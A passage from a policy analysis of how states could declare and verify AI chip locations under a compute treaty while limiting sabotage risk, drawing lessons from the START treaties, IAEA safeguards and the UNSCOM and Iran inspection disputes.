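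In the test violation, State A hides 50,000 chips across five small sites in a region with 350,000 declared chips. The hidden chips add only 2.9% to the national total but 14% to the region's, so a regional figure should make the violation easier to notice.

Pings would not directly reveal hidden chips, because those chips would not respond. Pings could confirm that the 350,000 declared chips are in the region, and manufacturers' records could show that other chips sold to State A had never responded. But some chips don't respond for innocent reasons, such as being broken, in storage or on a military network without an internet connection, so a region's declaration still needs a cross-check.

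One possible check is electricity use. At one kilowatt per chip, a region that declared 350,000 chips but held 400,000 could draw 400 MW for them instead of 350 MW. If the region's homes, factories and offices used 10,000 MW, the hidden chips would add 0.5% to the regional total, too little to notice. Separate figures for data centers would help, but chips don't run at full power all the time. If 350,000 chips ran at 85% of full power, they would use 298 MW, while 400,000 running at 75% would use 300 MW. A counterpart would have to know how busy the chips were before it could conclude anything from their electricity use.

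Estimating chip numbers from satellite images would not resolve this either, because the error in the estimate for the region's one 200,000-chip site alone could be larger than the violation.

Counting buildings works better if State A also declares how many sites each region has. Suppose a counterpart can find every larger site, has only some chance of finding each small one, and never mistakes another building for a data center. If it finds more sites than State A declared, it has caught the violation.

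| Chance of finding each small site | With full list of addresses | With number of sites per region | With national number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 38% | Below 0.1% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 85% | 3% |

Regional counts are a big improvement on a national count, but only for a counterpart that is already good at finding small sites. Such a counterpart has less need for addresses to plan an attack. If it had a 70% chance of finding each site, it would have found about 17 of State A's 25 declared small sites, so keeping the addresses secret would protect only the other eight or so.

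Regional counts also limit State A's ability to explain away suspicious small buildings. With a national count, it could claim that any 25 of them were its declared sites, but with a regional count it could claim only five in each region. However, each time it truthfully said that a building was a declared site, it would confirm another site's address.

### How large should a region be?

A region has to be large compared with the error in locating chips by ping. If State A were the size of France, each of its five regions would cover about 110,000 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of 187 km. About 78% of that circle lies within 100 km of its edge, so an error of 100 km would often make it impossible to determine which region a chip was in.

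An error of 20 km would reduce the uncertain part to about 20% of the region. But it would shrink the area in which each chip could be from about 31,000 square kilometers to 1,300, making the site much easier to find. State A could avoid some of this trade-off by drawing regional borders far from its data centers.

Protection is better measured by the number of buildings that could plausibly be one of the declared sites than by area, since an attacker with satellite images can ignore farms, forests and houses. In each of State A's regions, an attacker would be looking for five small sites. The table shows how many buildings it would have to hit on average if it chose among the candidates at random.

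| Plausible buildings in the region | To destroy one small site | To destroy all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 43 |
| 500 | 84 | 418 |

We can only guess how many candidate sites a real region would have. A 10 MW site is conspicuous enough that the number for State A may be closer to 10 than to 500. A 1 MW site is less conspicuous, and a region might have hundreds of buildings that look like one. State A could protect its small sites by splitting them into 250 buildings of 1 MW each, but inspectors would then have ten times as many places to check, and the draft treaty is meant to do the opposite, by moving small clusters into larger facilities.

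An attacker also has better options than striking at random. A sabotage team can visit the candidate buildings, look at their power connections and talk to people who work nearby, which might take a few weeks for 50 buildings. A terrorist group would learn very little from the regional figures, unless a region had only one or two sites. A rival state planning to destroy every site would learn how many to look for in each region and could stop searching once it had found them.

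### Who runs the servers

This protection assumes that counterparts see only the regional result, but whoever runs the landmark servers sees much more. A server needs a chip's internet address to contact it, and *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends checking the measured distance against routing records and asking internet providers about their networks. These checks are a sensible way to catch cheating, but the same records could identify the city or even the data center. Chips with the same address and nearly the same delay are probably in the same building, so the server operator could also estimate how many chips each site has.

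Repeated measurements can narrow the location further, because the server keeps the shortest time and each additional ping reduces the effect of temporary congestion. An operator who can add servers can also put them closer to the suspected site. If one of them gets a reply in 0.2 ms, the chip is within 20 km of it.

CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for export controls, but China would have little reason to trust a US-certified operator. Under an agreement, the inspectorate could run the servers itself and tell counterparts only whether each region's chips had passed. It would then hold something close to a list of the chips' addresses, which a spy or hacker could steal. The R Street Institute cites a range of 39 to 500 servers from CSET's analysis and warns that the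 network would be open to attack.

State A could limit what the operator learns by adding its own delays. Each server's delay would have to stay the same from one ping to the next, or the operator could gradually work out the true distance from the shortest replies. The delays would also have to be secret and different for each server, since an operator could cancel out a shared delay by comparing the servers' results.

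The region's border limits how much delay State A can add. Suppose a server stands at the center of a circular region with a radius of 187 km. A reply within 1.87 ms proves that the chip is inside, as long as nobody uses a link faster than fiber. A chip 50 km from the server needs at least 0.5 ms to reply, which leaves up to 1.37 ms for ordinary network delays and deliberately added delay. A chip 180 km away has less than 0.1 ms left for both. On an ordinary cable it would probably fail the test, and the inspectorate would have to put another server nearby, which would reveal much more about the chip's location.

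## Areas, tiers and timing in the START treaties

Two nuclear treaties combined areas, separate audiences and staggered deadlines in one declaration. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START, between the United States and Russia, ran from 2011 until February 2026. START I let each side declare its truck-mounted missiles by area. An area could be slightly larger than one of State A's regions would be if State A were the size of France.

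### Coordinates for silos, areas for trucks

Each side worried that the other might try to destroy its missiles in a first strike, and this affected how precisely the treaty's lists gave the location of each kind of weapon.

Silos can't move, so each side declared the coordinates of every silo. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required latitude and longitude only to the nearest minute, the same precision as in the Indian and Pakistani lists. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles had given some locations to the nearest second, or about 30 meters. According to an analysis of the annex on the Federation of American Scientists website, START I used coarser figures because Soviet negotiators said more exact ones might have military value. If two places within a minute of each other looked alike, the other side could ask about them, and the owner then had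 15 days to supply the seconds or another way to tell them apart.

The rounding probably protected very little, since both countries had satellites and a silo takes months to dig.

Missile trucks, by contrast, survived by driving out of their garrisons and hiding. Article VI of the *START Treaty*, as published by the U.S. State Department, limited each garrison, or "restricted area", to 5 square kilometers and ten launchers. Each garrison lay within a "deployment area" of at most 125,000 square kilometers. Each side gave the other a diagram of each garrison and the boundary points of each deployment area. The treaty restricted camouflage in general but allowed it in deployment areas.

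One nuclear warhead could destroy a garrison with all ten launchers at home. Dispersed launchers were much harder to hit. If a warhead destroyed every launcher within 5 km, covering a full deployment area would take at least

125,000 ÷ (π × 5²) ≈ 1,600 warheads,

which is more than the 1,550 that New START later allowed each country to deploy. A real attacker could do better by concentrating on roads and recent sightings. Still, the declaration told a rival where the trucks were based without telling it where they would be in a crisis.

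### Leaving the garrison and coming back

Road-mobile launchers could leave their garrisons for routine movements, relocation or dispersal. A relocation had to end within 25 days, and no more than 15% of a country's deployed road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, could be relocating at once.

In an exercise dispersal, a base could send out all its trucks for up to 30 days, at most twice in two years. The owner did not have to warn the other side. It had to report the start of the exercise within 18 hours and the end within eight hours, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*. The other side could not inspect the base while the trucks were out, but it could send inspectors afterward to count them. If a truck had not returned, the owner had to explain why and either take the inspectors to it or say where it was.

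An operational dispersal was for a real crisis, and the treaty did not limit how often one could happen or how long it could last. Dispersing let a side stop sending most notifications and refuse all inspections when it most feared an attack. It had to resume notifications within three days of announcing the end of the dispersal, and the other side could inspect again after four.

### Displays in the open

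Satellites can't easily follow missile launchers through a forest, but START I let each side count some of them at their bases. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display some of its weapons. For road-mobile missiles, the request named garrisons at one base holding up to 10% of the country's deployed launchers. Within 12 hours, the owner had to open the roofs of the shelters there and park the launchers beside them or halfway out. The launchers stayed in view until 18 hours after the request so that the other side could count them by satellite.

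A country with 300 launchers would have shown at most 30 at a time. The count confirmed that a garrison matched its entry in the declaration but gave no information about where the launchers would go the next day.

Twelve hours was also long enough to hide a few undeclared launchers in the woods, so displays alone could not prove that the declaration was complete. Other rules helped to check this. Each missile for a mobile launcher had a unique identifier, and the other side could station monitors at the factories that made those missiles. Garrisons could not have shelters for more launchers than the declaration listed.

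Data centers have no good equivalent. Satellites can already count the cooling units outside, and opening a roof would not show how many chips were working below. A counterpart could ask State A to run a site at full power for several hours while satellites measured the heat, but this would give only another rough estimate of power use, and inspectors would still have to go inside.

### What the public could see

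The data exchanged under START I filled a long memorandum listing the number, type and location of launchers, missiles, bombers and related facilities, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains. Article VIII of the treaty allowed either government to publish the original figures, which described both forces as of September 1, 1990. Coordinates and site diagrams went into a separate confidential agreement and were not to be "released to the public unless otherwise agreed". A later amendment made clear that each country could publish its own coordinates and diagrams.

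In practice the public saw a great deal. The two governments released totals twice a year. According to Kristensen, in *New START Data Exchange*, the United States would also supply the unclassified memorandum, which gave figures for each weapon and facility, on request. The names of missile bases were also public. The site armscontrol.ru lists six areas where Russia kept missiles in silos in mid-1997 and nine where it based truck-mounted ones.

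Outsiders could use the detailed lists to check other reports. For example, when a Russian newspaper said the Dombarovsky base was down to 46 missiles, analysts could learn from the next START I release which group of silos Russia had emptied.

New START kept the private exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes its database as listing the numbers, types and locations of the weapons it limited. But a US official told Kristensen in 2011 that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release". The first public fact sheet, with figures from February 2011, had six numbers:

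| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers | 1,124 | 865 |

Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* called this "slim picking" after the extensive lists of the earlier treaty. The missing detail mattered when the next figures showed that Russia's warhead count had risen to 1,566, above the 1,550 limit that would bind it from 2018. Kristensen's *New START Data* complained that the release gave no way to explain the change. A submarine might have come back from repairs, or Russia might have added warheads to its missiles, and a worried neighbor would interpret the two quite differently.

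Kristensen reported that three former American officials, including Linton Brooks, the former chief US negotiator for START, joined the call to restore the old level of detail. The United States then resumed publishing full data on its own forces. It did not publish Russia's because, according to Kristensen, it had agreed during the negotiations to a Russian demand that it stop. Outside analysts could therefore examine US forces much more closely than Russian ones.

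The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one of the critics, wanted the lists released but agreed that exact silo locations should stay classified. The critics objected to how little outsiders could learn. Washington and Moscow still had each other's detailed data and could still inspect, so the smaller public release did not weaken their verification. It hurt researchers and third countries, which had no other access. Smaller members of an AI agreement could also have to rely on what is made public.

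A larger difficulty in using START as a model is that the treaties had no separate inspectorate, so the most detailed version of each declaration went to the country most able to destroy the sites. Secrecy kept coordinates only from the public and third countries. Each side could accept this because its submarines at sea, and in Russia's case its truck-mounted missiles, could survive the loss of every silo and strike back. A country whose computing power is all in fixed buildings has no similar reserve that would survive an attack on them.

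### Early notice for silos, late notice for convoys

Besides the full update every six months, START I had a separate deadline for nearly every kind of change.

| Event | When the other side had to know |
|---|---|
| Full updated data | Within 30 days after each six-month period |
| Most changes in the data, such as an eliminated launcher | Within 5 days |
| Construction of a new silo | Within 5 days after digging began |
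| A new facility | At least 30 days before treaty-limited weapons appeared there or left it |
| A new missile factory | At least 90 days before the first missile left |
| Transport of a missile not in service | Within 48 hours after the trip ended |
| Relocation of a mobile launcher | At least 24 hours before departure |

Without the five-day notices, a change made at the start of a six-month period could have been seven months old when the other side learned of it.

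Most notices about fixed sites came early, but some details of movements were reported only after arrival. Keeping a silo secret had little value because it would soon be visible from space. A missile on a train or truck was vulnerable for only a few days, and delaying the report until it arrived protected it during that time. The advance notice for a relocating launcher gave its starting point and destination. Its positions along the way outside the deployment area, at least one for every four days, were reported only after it arrived.

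Under the draft AI treaty, by contrast, the United States and China would learn of every chip transfer 14 days ahead. A large shipment is easier to hijack or sabotage on the road than inside a guarded building. Under a START-like rule, the inspectorate could still approve each transfer beforehand, but counterparts would learn of it only after delivery, within 48 hours.

Both treaties also used timing to make inspections a surprise. Inspectors arrived at an agreed airport and only then named the site they wanted to see. The host had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving that site. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If State A had hidden its 50,000 extra chips inside five of its forty declared sites, inspectors visiting 18 sites at random would have about a 4% chance of missing all five, compared with 22% for the ten visits considered earlier.

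### After the exchanges stopped

In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and stopped sharing data. The United States said in March that it would stop too. In May, it voluntarily published its new total of 1,419 deployed warheads, The Moscow Times (2023) reported. Russia could no longer check that number as the treaty had intended, since the pandemic had stopped inspections in 2020 and they had never resumed.

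New START expired on February 5, 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention in *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

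Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026) reports that in July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service quickly. Such a claim would be hard to check by satellite, because a missile looks the same from above however many warheads it carries. Similarly, a data center with empty racks looks much like a full one from above.

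Nothing has yet replaced the data exchange. The Kremlin said in late September that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On November 19, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (AP, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*). Renshaw and Hunnicutt judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories (2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*).

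When New START ended, each side kept the information it had received. Russia still has the coordinates of every silo the United States declared, and the silos are still there. If an AI agreement collapsed, a rival would likewise keep any addresses it had received. State A might replace its chips every few years, but it would probably keep using the same buildings and power connections. A state can disclose less at first and add detail later, but an address it has disclosed stays useful to an attacker for as long as the site is in use.

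### Why areas protect a data center only until someone finds it

Data centers don't move, so a satellite photograph of one may stay accurate for decades, whereas a photograph of a missile truck is out of date as soon as the truck drives away. An attacker can therefore search an area for data centers slowly without losing track of the ones it has already found.

Suppose State A declares its twenty-five small sites only by region, and a rival has a 30% chance each year of finding any site it hasn't already found.

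| Years of searching | Small sites still hidden, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 |

The treaty's crisis rules would work badly for data centers for the same reason. A country that stopped reporting and sent its missile trucks into the forest gained protection in return for a temporary loss of verification. State A could suspend inspections in a crisis, but its data centers would stay where they were. The suspension would protect only the sites its rival hadn't found and any chips State A was hiding.

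State A could try to imitate the trucks by moving chips between buildings. Ten thousand chips fit in 1,250 standard eight-chip servers, which a convoy of trucks could carry. But the chips only work in a building with about 10 MW of power and cooling, so State A would have to build spare data centers in advance. With one spare for each small site, there would be fifty buildings, and a rival that had found them all would need to hit every one to be sure of destroying the 250,000 chips.

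State A could also cheat by filling five of the spare buildings with its 50,000 undeclared chips, which would look from outside like any others in the scheme. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check every building at nearly the same time, because State A could otherwise move servers ahead of them. START I avoided the equivalent problem by limiting the number of shelters in each garrison.

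### What a delay would hide

Delaying a declaration helps most when the information loses its military value quickly. A delay could hide a chip delivery until the trucks had unloaded. It could also hide a small data center, especially one inside an existing building, during construction, when a saboteur might find it easier to get in among the contractors. It would do almost nothing to hide a 200 MW campus, which is visible from space long before it opens.

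Delaying the declaration of small sites that are already running only postpones their exposure. If counterparts receive the addresses a year late, a rival with the search record assumed above would have found 30% of the sites by then and would learn the other 70% from the declaration.

Delay gives a cheater an excuse as well. If State A has six months to report new sites, and a counterpart spots one of its undeclared buildings in the second month, State A can say that the building was going to be in the next report. On the draft AI treaty's assumption about chip speed, the 50,000 hidden chips could in six months perform

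50,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations,

or about 780 times the size of training run that the treaty bans. START's five-day notices would cut the excuse to less than a week, and notice before chips arrive would remove it. The inspectorate therefore can't be the audience that waits.

### Three tiers in State A

A START-like schedule with a separate inspectorate might look like this:

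| | Inspectorate | Counterparts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen larger sites | Addresses, chip counts and serial numbers | Addresses | Included in the national total |
| Twenty-five small sites | The same | Number in each region | Included in the national total |
| New sites | 30 days before chips arrive | At the next six-monthly update, in the same form as existing sites | Included in the next annual total |
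| Chip transfers | In advance, for approval | Within 48 hours after delivery | Nothing |

The inspectorate could verify the forty declared sites as well as it could under full disclosure. It would name each site only after its team had entered the country. The public total would allow only the rough chip accounting already described for national totals.

Counterparts would have the most trouble with the undeclared buildings. Under the draft treaty, a counterpart that spotted a small data center could look it up in the register. Under this design, it would have to request an inspection by submitting the building's coordinates, and START's displays suggest a limit of seven requests a year. Inspectors would visit without first saying whether the building was declared, and would report only violations.

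The limit would lower the chance of detection somewhat. If the counterpart has a 30% chance of spotting each of the twenty-five declared small sites and each of the five undeclared ones, it will find nine on average and won't know which are declared. If it submits up to seven of them at random, its chance of exposing at least one undeclared site is about 74%, compared with 83% under full disclosure. It could raise that chance by concentrating on a region where it had found unusually many sites. Innocent buildings that look like data centers would use up requests and lower the chance.

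If a visit found nothing wrong, the counterpart would learn that the building was either a declared site or not a data center. With good images, it could often guess which. A persistent counterpart could have up to seven small sites confirmed each year, and all twenty-five within four years, but it would have to find them all first. It would also know from the regional counts how many were left.

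The schedule would protect State A better against the other attackers. A sabotage team would know only what its sponsor had found and would get no advance notice of chip shipments, while a terrorist group would see only a national total. This protection depends on the inspectorate keeping twenty-five addresses secret from the governments that fund and staff it. Neither side in START had to rely on anyone to keep locations secret in this way.

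## Disclosure to the inspectorate alone: nuclear safeguards

For more than half a century, governments have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where their nuclear plants are, and the agency has kept most of what it learns secret from other governments. Under a system called safeguards, its inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. An AI inspectorate that worked the same way could check all forty of State A's sites without giving counterparts any addresses. Counterparts would have to trust the inspectorate's conclusions, and State A would have to rely on the inspectorate's staff and computer systems to keep its information secret.

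### What states declare

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement modeled on INFCIRC/153, a text from the early 1970s. Many also have an Additional Protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board approved the model protocol in 1997, after inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret nuclear program alongside the one it declared. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces both models.

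Under INFCIRC/153, a state gives the agency an inventory of its nuclear material and reports any change within 30 days after the end of the month. It also supplies "design information" on each plant, including its location, capacity, main equipment layout and how the operator tracks material. The Additional Protocol adds a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it. A saboteur would value those maps and layouts more than most of what the draft AI treaty's register would contain.

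The protocol requires less detail where it is less important. A state gives the location and capacity of each uranium mine, but it can report production as a national total unless the agency asks about a particular mine. It also reports smaller stocks of unprocessed uranium as a combined amount, without giving their locations. An AI inspectorate could do the same for the smallest clusters. The draft treaty requires an address for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If states instead reported a total for clusters below 1,000 and gave addresses only on request, anyone who stole the declarations would find far fewer addresses in them.

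### Who may see a declaration

INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to give any state, organization or person what it learns through safeguards, apart from a few exceptions.

| Audience | What it may receive |
|---|---|
| Agency staff | What their safeguards duties require them to know |
| The declaring state | Inspection results, the agency's conclusions about it and copies of its own inventory |
| The Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries | Specific information, but only as far as the agency must share it to do its job |
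| Everyone else | Summaries, if the Board decides to publish them and the states directly concerned agree |

Other governments therefore learn very little about a country with no reported problems. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, explain that the agency's annual report gives general results but not results for individual states. For 2007, it covered 82 states with both a safeguards agreement and a protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 47 of them had remained in peaceful use. For the other 35, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still looking for signs of anything undeclared. By 2024 the agency was applying safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

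The distinction between the 47 and the 35 would be useful in a compute declaration, because a counterpart would want to know whether the inspectorate had only counted the chips at State A's declared sites or had also looked for others and found none.

States worried about secrecy when they negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997, because they would be handing over much more information than before. Japan pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which had rules on handling documents, staff conduct, protecting sites during inspections and responding to breaches. Germany wanted every member country to treat a leak by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Korea proposed a small independent commission to oversee the system, and Brazil noted that it would be hard to prosecute an inspector who leaked information after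 leaving the agency.

Article 15 of the protocol adopted little of this. It requires a "stringent regime" covering roughly the same subjects as the chemical weapons annex, but leaves the agency and its Board to decide what the regime contains. The agency had argued that practical measures would need constant updating. That is a good reason to keep computer security rules out of a treaty, but it doesn't apply to penalties, which the protocol also leaves out.

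### Plans that stay in the country

INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask the agency to examine design information on the state's own premises if the state considers it especially sensitive. The state need not send such documents to the agency, provided that inspectors can easily return to examine them.

For data centers, this rule would be most useful for the floor plans, wiring diagrams and cooling layouts that sabotage teams lack. An inspector could study them in a reading room in State A's capital before a visit and leave them there, so someone who later broke into the inspectorate's computers would not find them.

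The rule protects addresses much less well than it protects details such as the electrical system of a large data center, which few people could memorize. Almost anyone could memorize twenty-five addresses, and the inspectors will travel to those places anyway.

The Additional Protocol also provides for "managed access", which lets a state limit what inspectors see during a visit to protect commercial secrets or physical security. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the state decides what is commercially sensitive, but the IAEA decides which checks are essential. State A could therefore cover customers' names and keep inspectors away from the guards' control room, but it could not stop them from counting chips. The negotiators left out "classified" information as a separate reason for limiting access because they found the category too vague. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission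 (NRC) regulation lets an IAEA representative see relevant classified information at a plant, but only with written authorization for that individual.

INFCIRC/153 even lets a state take material out of safeguards while using it for military purposes other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. The agency learns the total amount and composition of the material but receives no classified information about the activity. A similar exemption for AI chips would be dangerous, because a state could declare 50,000 chips as military and inspectors could not check the number or what the chips were doing.

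### Intelligence goes in, conclusions come out

When a counterpart spots a suspicious building in State A by satellite, it can't check the register itself. It has to give the location to the inspectorate, which checks the register and sends inspectors if the building isn't listed. The inspectorate gives the counterpart no information in return.

Under the Additional Protocol, an exporting country tells the IAEA what nuclear equipment it has sold and where the buyer plans to use it, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm this. Countries that export AI chips could likewise tell the inspectorate which chips they have sold to State A. The inspectorate could then check the serial numbers against the register without showing the register to anyone.

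In principle, one-way sharing does not make detection less likely. With the 30% chance of spotting each small site assumed earlier, a counterpart would find about nine and could report them all to the inspectorate, which could check them against its list in a few minutes. The chance of exposing at least one undeclared site would be 83%, the same as with the full register, compared with 74% under the START-like limit of seven requests a year.

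But the inspectors' movements can reveal part of the register. If they visited only buildings that were not on it, a counterpart could conclude that any data center they ignored was declared. It might report hundreds of buildings to see which ones the inspectors skipped. The inspectorate could limit this by requiring evidence with each report and by also visiting declared sites at random.

A bigger problem is that governments choose what intelligence to give the IAEA, and that choice can matter a great deal. In 1992 the agency's own samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs then pointed to two undeclared waste sites, and in February 1993 the agency showed them to its Board to support a demand for access. The intelligence was useful, but North Korea still refused access, and a month later it announced that it was leaving the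 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A decade later, the United States gave the agency documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, but the agency found they were forged. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, and the United States did not brief the agency about the building until the following April. A counterpart that finds State A's hidden chips might likewise decide that bombing them is quicker than reporting them.

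Even honest reports can skew inspections. If one great power has much better satellites than anyone else, inspectors will mostly go where it looks, and its allies will get fewer visits. That power could also file a false report to send inspectors into a laboratory that interests it. The inspectorate would need its own analysts and commercial satellite images, as the IAEA has, and should choose a large share of its visits independently.

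### American spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

One-way sharing broke down in Iraq in the 1990s. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998. It had few experts and little intelligence of its own, so governments supplied both. The United States flew U-2 spy planes for UNSCOM, and many UNSCOM inspectors stayed on their own governments' payrolls.

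From 1996, UNSCOM's inspectors also carried radio scanners to record the communications of Iraqi units they suspected of moving weapons to avoid inspection. UNSCOM knew about the recording and wanted it, but relied on foreign intelligence services to decode the results.

It is well established that American intelligence used UNSCOM's inspections as cover. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. In March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. Citing government employees and classified documents, the paper said the United States had used the devices for three years to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

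The purpose of the eavesdropping is less certain. American officials said it was meant to help inspectors find hidden weapons, but Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, complained that Washington had stopped giving UNSCOM the results. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the end, denied letting the United States use UNSCOM for spying.

It is also unclear how much the inspections contributed to the choice of bombing targets. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. William Arkin, a military analyst, noted that many of the targets belonged to the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and argued that the inspections had helped planners choose them. This is plausible, since UNSCOM had spent years studying those forces. But the United States had other sources, and a list of targets doesn't show which source was used to identify each one.

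UNSCOM's inspectors left just before the bombing and never returned. The body that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that it should receive intelligence but not pass any on.

Iraq's written declarations played a minor part in the spying, which depended on the inspectors' presence and on equipment they had a legitimate reason to install. An AI inspectorate might put monitoring devices inside State A's data centers, where a hidden transmitter could pick up far more than an army's communications. State A should be able to take apart a randomly chosen share of these devices before they are installed, and the inspectorate should buy the devices from more than one country.

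### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iranian media published what they said were secret Israeli documents, part of a large cache that Iran's intelligence ministry claimed to have taken from Israel. According to the Iranian reports, the documents showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated, and that Rafael Grossi, now the agency's head, had worked closely with Israeli officials. Grossi has denied acting for Israel.

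No independent investigator is known to have authenticated the documents. Even genuine letters between Grossi and Israeli diplomats would prove little, because Israel is a member of the agency and its diplomats routinely deal with agency officials. A list of scientists that came from the agency's files would be much more serious.

Israel also had other sources for the information it needed. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders announced the one at Fordow in 2009. The UN Security Council published the names of some leading scientists in its sanctions lists. Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. According to Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026), Iran's foreign minister has acknowledged a probable leak inside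 the government. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul* reported that recent incidents had exposed major gaps in the country's security. These other sources don't rule out a leak from the agency, but they make the success of the attacks poor evidence of one.

Iran has continued to accuse the agency. In September 2026 it said that confidentiality breaches there had exposed information that helped people sabotage nuclear plants, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Outsiders can't test these charges because the records of what information the agency held and who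 opened it are confidential.

Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) cites a narrower, better-supported complaint from an Iranian spokesman, that agency reports repeatedly reach Western media before their official release. This does often happen. On November 13, for example, reporters were describing the agency's latest report on Iran the week before the Board met to discuss it. Because the agency has long suspected Iran, these reports have included figures for individual plants that it would keep confidential for most countries. If an AI inspectorate had a similar board, its reports should identify sites by code numbers.

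The best-documented leak from the agency went to a state under inspection. In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials circulated some of them between 2004 and 2006. A government can use such documents to learn what inspectors suspect and prepare a cover story. In 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty of confidentiality. If the newspaper was right, Iran had by then held some of the documents for years. An inspectorate may therefore have no known leaks only because nobody has noticed them.

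Iran responded to the 2025 attacks with a law, in effect from July 2025, that suspended cooperation with the agency and required Iran's top security council to approve inspections. The inspectors left within days. Some returned in August to watch the refueling of the Bushehr reactor. In September the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. War broke out again on February 28, 2026, and attackers hit more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

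By late 2026 the agency had still not visited the sites bombed in June 2025. Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, which was undamaged, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. When the agency proposed talks on resuming inspections, Iran replied that talks were impossible in the current security situation, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's envoy argued that blaming Iran for the interruption would confuse cause and effect. At the end of November Iran was still rejecting demands for inspections and wanted the strikes condemned, according to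 Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

Iran would probably have restricted inspections after the bombing even if it had not suspected a leak. The accusations give it another reason and make it harder for a later Iranian government to readmit the same inspectors.

### Spies and hackers

An international inspectorate has to hire people from many countries, some of whose governments will ask them for favors. More than 900 people from 95 countries carry out the IAEA's safeguards work, according to Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*. Outsiders may also offer money. Iran cited an American reward for information about its nuclear program as one reason for refusing access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

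The risk grows with the number of people who can open a file. Suppose twenty employees can read State A's full register, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of giving it to someone else, independently of the others. The chance of a leak in one year is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%,

and over ten years it is 63%. If only five people could read the register, the ten-year risk would be 22%. Nobody knows the true rate for each employee, but the calculation shows why the number of readers matters so much when addresses stay useful for decades.

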